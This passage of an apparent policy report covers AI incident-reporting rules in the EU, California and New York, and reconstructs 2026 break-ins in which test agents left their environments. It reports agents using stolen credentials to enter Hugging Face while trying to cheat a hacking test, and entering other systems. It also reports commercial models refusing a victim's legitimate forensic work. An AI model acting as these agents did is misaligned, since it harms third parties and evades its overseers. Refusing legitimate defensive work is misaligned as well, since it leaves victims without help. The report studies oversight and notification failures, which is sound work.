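Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate reporting deadlines for "high-risk" systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* gives them as 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. They resemble the Code's deadlines, but they apply to providers of particular systems and include no five-day category for cyberattacks. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

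### California and New York

California's law, known as SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
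- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

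These definitions leave out most break-ins by agents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply to OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law after vetoing a broader bill.

OpenAI has also asked for a change that would have developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help a developer find out sooner that its agents had broken into a third party's systems, but the law would still need a separate duty to tell the third party.

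New York copied California's definitions but set a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life, the same as California's.

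*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), which predates the final text, describes the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, a developer that spends three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies could still report on time.

Neither New York nor California asks for much detail. A New York report contains the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California asks for the same four items. An official would probably have to contact the developer again before acting on a report.

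| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who else may see the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious incident in which the developer's model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the developer becomes aware | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Confidential under Article 78 |
| SB 53 | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; state officials may pass it on |
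| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | The department may pass it on |
| CAISI and UK AISI | The developer's choice | None | Staff who test the developer's models | Depends on agreements and public-records law |

The EU, California and New York reporting rules have very different triggers. Suppose a test agent breaks into a European hospital's records on 1 June without hurting anyone, and the developer finds out on 1 August. If the breach counts as serious, a developer that has signed the EU Code must send the AI Office a first report by 6 August, 66 days after the break-in. California and New York would probably receive no report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU report would identify the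 hospital as the victim, but none of the three rules requires the developer to tell the hospital.

### Voluntary contact with the testing institutes

As Kolt and colleagues describe, an order by President Biden required developers to tell the US federal government about the training of very large models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. CAISI, under its earlier name, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Contact with CAISI and UK AISI is voluntary, as is the White House Accord of September 2026.

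The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* explains that governments set up such institutes without enforcement powers to protect their early access to models, which developers grant because the relationship is not adversarial. The report summarises a closed session in London in December 2025, where 36 experts from 12 countries met as part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law. Without enforcement powers, the people best able to understand an accident often can't compel anyone to act on it, while regulators with that power often lack the expertise. Few formal channels connect the two groups.

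Some developers have promised to contact governments on their own initiative. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's safety policy in late 2025 included a promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than a certain standard. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model posed a serious, unresolved risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Both promises depend on what a model can do, so they would not necessarily apply to a break-in by an agent that the developer considered well understood.

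### Whether anyone answers

| Agency | Intake in December 2026 | Published figures | Where a report can go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Receives signatories' reports | The Code requires none | Developers also report to national authorities where applicable |
| Cal OES | Online portal open | Yearly summaries from 2027 | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York's new office | Reporting duty begins in January 2027 | Yearly reports from 2028 | The department may pass reports on |
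| CAISI and UK AISI | Contact through testing staff | None required | Few formal links to regulators |

When the European Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs who had led the drafting of the safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them. They wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they complained that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to watch developments at the frontier. An office this short of staff can receive a report about a power grid within the two-day deadline, but it may struggle to assess the report in time to help.

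California gave the job of receiving reports to an existing organisation. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a secure portal on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's website. This follows the Forum's advice at the May 2026 NIST workshop to build on institutions that already know how to respond to incidents. A cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to report an AI agent breaking into servers, although most such break-ins fall outside the law's definition of an incident. The Cal OES page gives a web link and a QR code but no telephone number.

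Neither state system had public totals at the end of 2026. Cal OES must produce yearly summaries of anonymised, combined information from 1 January 2027, according to the text of the law in Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's office will publish its first annual report in 2028, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The EU Code contains only commitments by companies, so it doesn't oblige the AI Office to publish a count or acknowledge a report.

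Passing a warning to another country is even harder. California's attorney general and Cal OES may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision does not mention foreign governments or victims. If a developer told Cal OES about a break-in at an Australian agency, the warning would probably have to reach Australia through the US federal government. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, and that rule wouldn't have to require reports to the state. The Athens participants recommended secure channels for incidents that affect several countries.

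*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that how California applies its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York had already copied California's definitions, including the gap that excluded the Hugging Face break-in.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has the best-documented arrangement for taking calls at night. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, it said that it has a 24/7 duty roster and a 24-hour communication protocol with named contacts at government agencies, and that it had held at least one full emergency drill in the previous year. These are the company's own claims, and the drill may not have included the agencies. OpenAI told the institute that it has staff on call across several functions, but did not mention a phone number that agencies could call.

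SB 53 comes close to requiring a public contact. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". This could help a system's owner who suspects a particular company. But the law sets no deadline for a reply, and an unattended web form would seem to satisfy the requirement.

The Athens report says much the same about organisations in general: many have untested response plans and communication channels they have never tried under realistic conditions. Aviation and nuclear operators routinely rehearse emergencies. The Future Society's summary doesn't represent a consensus of the participants, but it is consistent with the three reporting rules, none of which requires an agency and a developer to rehearse a call together.

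### Duties to report and voluntary warnings

The rules only partly justify the Frontier Model Forum's fear that sharing a warning could trigger a legal duty to report. Under the EU Code and SB 53, that duty depends on what happened and what the developer knows. Telling a competitor about an accident does not create the duty, but it does leave a dated record of what the developer knew.

Suppose a developer's safety team e-mails other companies on a Monday about an agent that may have broken into someone's network, and the developer's lawyers decide 11 days later that the event was a serious breach. A regulator could argue that the EU's five-day reporting period began with the e-mail and ended on the Saturday of the first week. Next time, the lawyers may want to read the e-mail before anyone sends it, which would delay the warning to other companies.

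In the law's opening findings, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but found that not all of these developers reported consistently and sufficiently. It concluded that the government and the public needed mandatory reports, and that officials could not respond effectively to dangers unless they heard about them promptly. The argument for mandatory reports is strongest for accidents that embarrass a company, because companies have the least reason to report those voluntarily.

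Lawmakers have also tried to make reporting less risky for companies. California exempts reports from public-records requests and lets developers amend them later. In New York, according to Berman and Oberfield, a developer can qualify its report by distinguishing what it controlled from what third parties controlled. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that only New York's attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act, because the Act gives private parties no right to sue. This protects developers from private lawsuits under the Act, but victims of unreported accidents cannot use it to seek compensation.

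The Athens participants saw faults in both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Companies that fear punishment may hide accidents. A purely mandatory system may produce poor reports filed only to comply, while a purely voluntary one may miss the most serious cases. They suggested requiring reports of severe incidents and keeping voluntary channels for near misses, which is close to what the Forum wants. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and describes itself as the first systematic study of these design choices for AI in the United States.

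The remaining disagreement is over which accidents count as severe. The EU Code can require a developer to report, within five days, a break-in that exposes confidential records but injures nobody, while California would usually leave reporting to the developer's discretion. The EU's rule on Model Reports also brings some near misses into the mandatory system, the overlap the Forum warned about. To find out whether this discourages sharing, researchers would need the Forum's unpublished totals of warnings exchanged before and after the duties began.

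## The agent break-ins of 2026: who warned whom, and when

Organisations have long paid specialists to break into their computers, and the two sides have worked out ways to keep defenders from mistaking a test for a crime. Many of the agent break-ins of 2026 also began with tests, but the organisations whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part and did not know whom to ask.

### How security testers avoid being taken for attackers

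Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The tester and the client first sign a written scope, which lists the systems the tester may attack, the systems that are off limits, the permitted methods and the dates. Whoever signs for the client needs authority over every system the tester may attack. In September 2019 two testers from the security company Coalfire set off an alarm at night in a county courthouse in Iowa. They carried a letter from the state court administration, which had hired them, but the sheriff arrested them because the building belonged to the county. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following January.

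Testers also declare the internet addresses their traffic will come from, so an attack from one of those addresses on the agreed dates is probably the test. In a secret exercise, only a few trusted contacts have the list, like the "trusted agents" in American military exercises. The client keeps it from the ordinary defenders to find out whether they would notice an attack unaided.

Each side names a contact whom the other can reach at any hour during the test, and a deputy. They exchange telephone numbers beforehand, over a channel that an intruder on the client's network can't read. They also agree on a stop word. When either contact uses it, the testers stop at once and discuss the reason later. A hospital, for example, might use it because a ward suddenly needs the system being tested.

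If a defender notices something suspicious during a secret test, the two contacts check whether it is the test:

1. The client's contact sends the testers the time, the source address and the name of the affected machine.
2. The testers compare these details with their own log and answer "ours" or "not ours".
3. If the activity is theirs, the client's contact decides whether to tell the defenders or let them go on investigating.
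4. If it is not, the client treats it as a real attack. The testers usually pause so that their traces don't get mixed up with the intruder's.

A careless "ours" leaves a real attacker in the system, so testers who don't log everything they do can't safely answer.

A developer could use all of this with an organisation that had agreed to be a target. Hugging Face had made no such agreement with OpenAI. A list of OpenAI's addresses would have been of limited use anyway, because the agents relayed traffic through a program that someone else was running on rented servers, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. A developer can check whether activity is its own without the two sides having agreed on targets in advance, but the victim has to find the right person at the developer, and the developer's logs have to be good enough for that person to answer.

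### How strangers reach one another

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that apparently unintentionally overloaded thousands of computers. A friend posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it. The message took more than a day to reach most readers, because the network was clogged and many administrators had disconnected their machines. Soon afterwards the US defence research agency funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the first computer emergency response team.

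Many countries and large companies now have such teams. A victim can give its national team the IP addresses an attack came from. That team can ask its counterpart abroad to find the company that rents out the servers, and the company can look up the customer who rented them. FIRST, an international association of response teams, keeps a directory of its members' contacts. The teams mark sensitive messages with a colour that shows how far recipients may share them.

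Organisations also publish their own contacts. Internet address registers list a mailbox for abuse complaints, and a 2022 technical standard describes a text file where website owners can give a security contact. Hugging Face included a security e-mail address in its disclosure of 16 July, so anyone with information could write to it.

These routes are slow for a victim trying to identify an unknown operator. The contact listed for a server belongs to the company that rents it out, and that company's customer may be another victim whose account the agents are using without permission. Most security mailboxes are meant for reports of flaws in the owner's products, so an employee who reads "your agent is on our servers" may not know which colleague could check.

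### Hugging Face, day by day

Both companies published timelines of the Hugging Face break-in. The times in the table are in UTC and come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last intruder action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

| 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
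| Sat 27 June | A monitoring tool reports odd network activity; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | |
| Sun 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down | |
| Tue 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| Wed 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet; staff don't notice | |
| Sat 11 July, 04:38 | | Agents obtain internal data for the first time |
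| Mon 13 July, 14:14 | | Last intruder action that Hugging Face could recover |
| Thu 16 July | | Discloses the break-in without knowing who did it |
| Fri 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | |
| Sun 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports odd activity on an internal server; staff start stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| Mon 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact | Recognises two of the credentials |
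| Tue 21 July | Says publicly that its models were responsible | |

All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend, and the break-in started shortly after midnight on a Saturday, New York time, where Hugging Face is based. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

The date Hugging Face detected the intruder is uncertain. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it detected the attack on Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face wrote on the Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

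By then Hugging Face had examined more than 17,000 recorded actions and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. The software looked like a tool for security research. Hugging Face didn't know which AI model it used, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It referred throughout to an "attacker" who was not bound by any usage policy.

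Some of the agents' behavior was odd for a criminal. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, told the Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a thief could sell. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later analysis, noticed that the agents ran every destructive command to its cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. Neither clue proved that the break-in was an accident, because a patient spy might also avoid breaking things and might want to study how others defend themselves.

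Hugging Face turned to outside forensic specialists and the police. It also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, and they blocked many of the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which they could run on their own machines. A duty officer at Anthropic with the power to lift the block might have saved some time.

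OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July, but neither knew they were dealing with the same incident. Accounts differ on the date. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, says the companies first discussed the break-in on or around 20 July. OpenAI's report gives the most specific account, and Reuters' date is compatible with contact on 17 July if its sources didn't count a customer's question.

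The alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face's. The staff who investigated it found an outside account where agents had been storing files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that the company had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

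This exchange identified the operator convincingly, because an impostor was unlikely to have the two stolen keys and each company could check the other's evidence against its own. It did not establish whether OpenAI had intended the attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the next day that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record, which added that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Hugging Face's later analysis, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), explained the break-in as an attempt to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents taking the test had inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. The analysis also cleared ExploitGym's maintainers, who had no part in running OpenAI's test.

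### What an earlier message would have changed

OpenAI could have sent a useful warning at several points if the right people had known what its agents were doing.

| Date | What OpenAI could have told Hugging Face | What Hugging Face could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have used your users' exposed credentials to write to your site | Cancel the credentials and look for similar activity |
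| 8 July | Agents from a hacking test are online and looking for test material on your site | Watch for them and ask OpenAI to stop the test |
| 10 July | Agents have 14 working credentials belonging to your users | Cancel them, about 19 hours before the first internal data leaked |
| 13 July | The intruders were ours, and we know where they put the copied files | Secure the files and stop looking for a criminal |

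The May incident came from a separate training run, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting it to the July break-in. It is still relevant because an internal team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access around that time. If it had been warned then, Hugging Face would have learned six weeks earlier that agents were using its users' credentials.

A warning on 10 July might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents could have looked for other credentials. But the defenders would have known before the weekend what to look for. By Willison's account, the agents went from their first foothold to full control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A message on Monday 13 July would have come too late to stop them, though it would have spared Hugging Face a week of not knowing who had its data.

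OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. If the estimate is right, OpenAI would have had time to warn Hugging Face.

### The other companies in the agents' path

OpenAI warned JFrog, a software company, much sooner. The server that OpenAI's responders shut down on 5 July ran JFrog software, and the agents had found an unknown flaw in it. OpenAI reported the flaw the next day. Software companies have well-established procedures for reporting flaws to one another, and the responders already understood what had happened. Reporting a flaw is also less embarrassing than telling a company that your agents have been in its systems.

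JFrog could fix its software, but no procedure led anyone to tell Hugging Face that agents in an OpenAI test had been breaking out of their restrictions, and on 6 July there was no known victim to notify.

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added to its original disclosure that the incident also involved four accounts on four other services. The agents used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. OpenAI had also found a few more accounts that agents had entered during other tests. It said it would "continue to notify service owners directly", but gave no dates and didn't name the services, so account holders would have to learn of a break-in from the service.

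On the same day, Reuters named one company anyway, reporting that the agents had entered systems at Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The next day Hugging Face changed its post to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was intact and that the agents had entered a program belonging to one of Modal's customers. Anyone who read only the first reports could have blamed the wrong company. Forlini describes the change as quiet. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such corrections are no sign of failure as long as each is dated, so that readers can see what the companies knew and when.

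### The Australian portal

An OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

| Period | What OpenAI knew | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to a day in August | It had not identified the access | 44 to 74 days |
| That day to 10 September | It had identified the access, but the government had not heard | 10 to 40 days |

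These are ranges because the exact day in August is missing. Even on the shortest estimate, OpenAI knew ten days before Australian officials did. By then the Hugging Face break-in had been public for weeks, so OpenAI had reason to treat another case as urgent.

A message in August would have let Australian staff examine their logs while the records were fresher, look for the same weakness in other government websites and prepare an explanation for the public, though it could not have prevented the access. A first notice with the date, the system and a telephone number would have been enough.

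Governments differ in how soon they want to be notified, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane said, but a developer can ask each of them beforehand. The public mailbox that OpenAI used was a separate problem, because messages there can go unread and officials may not learn of a warning on the day it is sent. A named contact on the Australian side would have removed that uncertainty.

### The German wiki and the tests run by others

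Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site, in a sequence of events much like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI employees apparently knew, but the company said nothing in public. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Their statements are hard to check, though Nolan also describes strong circumstantial evidence in Reuters' story that the company knew. None of this shows whether OpenAI had privately told the wiki's operators.

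A small volunteer-run site would find it especially hard to work this out alone. It may have no security staff or contracted forensic specialists, and its administrators might reasonably take hundreds of strange edits for vandalism. They could block the accounts, but wouldn't know that the editors were agents that might return by another route.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, and it traced the breaches to wrongly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest test three to four months after it took place. Anthropic had itself also told the US government about its model's visa applications on the State Department website, which shows that a developer can report an awkward incident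 without outside pressure.

The Meta and Google cases happened during tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security of AI models. When an outside company runs a test, it may be the first to see that an agent has left the test environment, while the developer knows more about the model. If their contract doesn't specify who warns the affected organisation, each may wait for the other. The organisation probably wouldn't think to contact a testing company whose name isn't in its logs.

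UK AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July add a government body to the chain. The institute's tests that summer included one in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed a real person on GitHub to approve malware. In such a case, part of the British government knows immediately, but the person on GitHub and the government of the country where they live do not. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular were separate from the one at Hugging Face. People who hear of several break-ins within a few weeks may take them for a single campaign, so it helps if developers say which ones are unrelated.

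### The notification times compared

A dash marks a missing date.

| Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to the affected party | Notice to a government | Public disclosure | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from the victim | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 from first access to notice |
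| Program of a Modal customer, 9 July | – | – | – | 28 July | 19 from access to disclosure |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | August | – | 10 September | – | 84 from access to notice |
| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models, from April | – | – | – | 30 July | 91 to 120 from the earliest test to disclosure |
| Visa applications filed by an Anthropic model | – | The US government was the affected party | Anthropic reported it; date – | – | – |
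| Meta and Google cases in Irregular's tests | – | – | – | – | – |
| UK AISI's runs, 25–28 July | – | – | UK AISI is itself a government body | – | – |
| German wiki, earlier in 2026 | Weeks before Reuters' report, according to unnamed employees | – | – | By 7 September, by Reuters | – |

Among the cases with a known disclosure date, the column for notices to affected parties has the most gaps. Developers' public statements usually describe what the agents did and what the company has changed since. Developers could easily add the date the victim heard, and without it outsiders can't tell whether warnings are getting faster.

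### Not knowing and not telling

A perfect hotline from OpenAI to Hugging Face would have brought the warning forward by a day at most, because OpenAI could not send one until it knew there was something to warn about. Hugging Face's first internal data leaked at 04:38 on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, 8 days and 7 hours later. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face at some time on 20 July, between 12 and 36 hours after the alert. It spent part of that time finding out what had happened, and told Hugging Face the same day it recognised the connection.

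In the Australian case, 10 to 40 of the 84 days (12% to 48%) came after OpenAI had identified the access. A named contact and a rule to send a short first notice could have removed most of that delay. The German wiki may have lost the largest share of time this way, if the employees' accounts are right and nobody told its operators. In that case, having a way to reach the operators would have mattered less than deciding to contact them.

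A line that victims can call is different because a victim's question can alert a developer that doesn't yet know about the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, which OpenAI's staff could have recognised at once, before any alert of their own. If Hugging Face had found the name by 13 July and had been able to ask the large developers whether the server was theirs, it might have had its answer a week earlier. OpenAI's report doesn't say which day Hugging Face found the name, so the gain could have been smaller. Asking the same question on 17 July, when OpenAI was asking about its own data, would still have brought the answer three days earlier.

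Some of OpenAI's own leaders were also uninformed. The staff on call on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal server as a message board, and a week later responders knew that agents had taken control of it. But according to the company's report, neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. A hotline to the outside doesn't help if the person who answers it hasn't been told what the on-call staff know.

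### The developers' explanations and their critics

OpenAI attributes the late discovery partly to the nature of the test. It had switched off safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full hacking skills. It also describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible test questions, very persistent models and messages between agents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models now have so many capabilities that one can lose track of any single one. According to Paganini, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI runs many tests at once, which makes them hard to watch closely.

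These explanations account for some of the surprise, but a test that measures hacking skills with the safeguards off needs the closest monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The decision of 27 June is harder to defend than the failure to foresee an unknown software flaw, because staff had the evidence and let the test run.

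Critics also objected to OpenAI's account of events. In its first disclosure, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the attack on its own servers, but OpenAI learned of the connection to the Hugging Face break-in from a conversation with Hugging Face. In late July, Reuters reported that OpenAI had realised its role only after Hugging Face's public post. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" without naming them, but its technical report a month later confirmed Reuters's main point.

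Delangue called for "radical transparency" on 25 July and asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces so that researchers could study them, according to *‘Unprecedented event’: Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI* in The Indian Express. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after its review. The 37-page report came out on 26 August, alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

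*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices and states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which excluded the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the contacts with Hugging Face from 17 to 20 July. The investigators could confirm how about 1,200 agents behaved, but the dates of the warnings rest mainly on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face supports one of those dates, having said in the week of 20 July that it had only just learned who was responsible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

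OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. On 19 July more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, so the new procedure would be much faster if staff follow it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

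The plan is much vaguer about notifying people outside the company. It assigns responsibility for "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate", but sets no time limit and doesn't explain when a notification would be inappropriate. Under these rules, a victim could wait weeks to hear about a break-in that an OpenAI employee learned of within half an hour.

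## What developers agreed after the break-ins, and what competition law allows

After the break-ins, developers made several public promises, mostly about how each would control its own models. Promises between developers are legally harder because US law limits what competitors may agree on.

### What the documents promise

In August 2026, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance was drafting rules for reporting incidents. More than 120 organisations backed the proposed framework, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participants would have to disclose certain mishaps involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. The draft called for developers, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, so a developer and an organisation whose systems its agent had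 entered could belong to the same scheme. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the alliance's founders.

In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, along with senior staff at Meta and Google DeepMind.

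The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. They signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't commit their employers.

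On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate a slower pace. Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that OpenAI would also have "independent evaluators with employee-like access". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces his post. Evaluators with that access might have seen the alerts that OpenAI's staff misjudged in June and July. They would probably still need the developer's permission to warn a victim, unless their contract gave it in advance.

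President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises the four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

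- Run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- Have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- Give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing the work and receiving the auditors' reports.

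The companies also promised that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" on safety. A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories wrote "will" only here. They wrote that they "believe" each company "should" have the four layers of control. The official's reading is slightly harsh, because the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* ends with the companies declaring themselves "committed to doing this", though neither wording has legal force.

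The meetings could still help developers reach one another. xAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum but signed the Accord, so its safety staff now have a reason to meet their counterparts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Amazon and Microsoft are in the Forum but did not sign.

The Accord, "Pacing the Frontier", and the pledges on evaluators don't set up a contact line or a notice period, and none of them requires a developer to warn a system's owner that the developer's agent has entered it. The SAFE draft comes closest, because it would require disclosure of some mishaps.

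*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, its members met the six companies and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But all of the milestones concern the companies' internal arrangements, and outsiders who find a strange agent on their servers still have no contact to call.

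### Hotlines for agents

In September 2026, researchers opened two hotlines that AI agents can use to report other agents. Before the break-ins, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) had already proposed a system in which people, and agents that deal with other agents, could report incidents.

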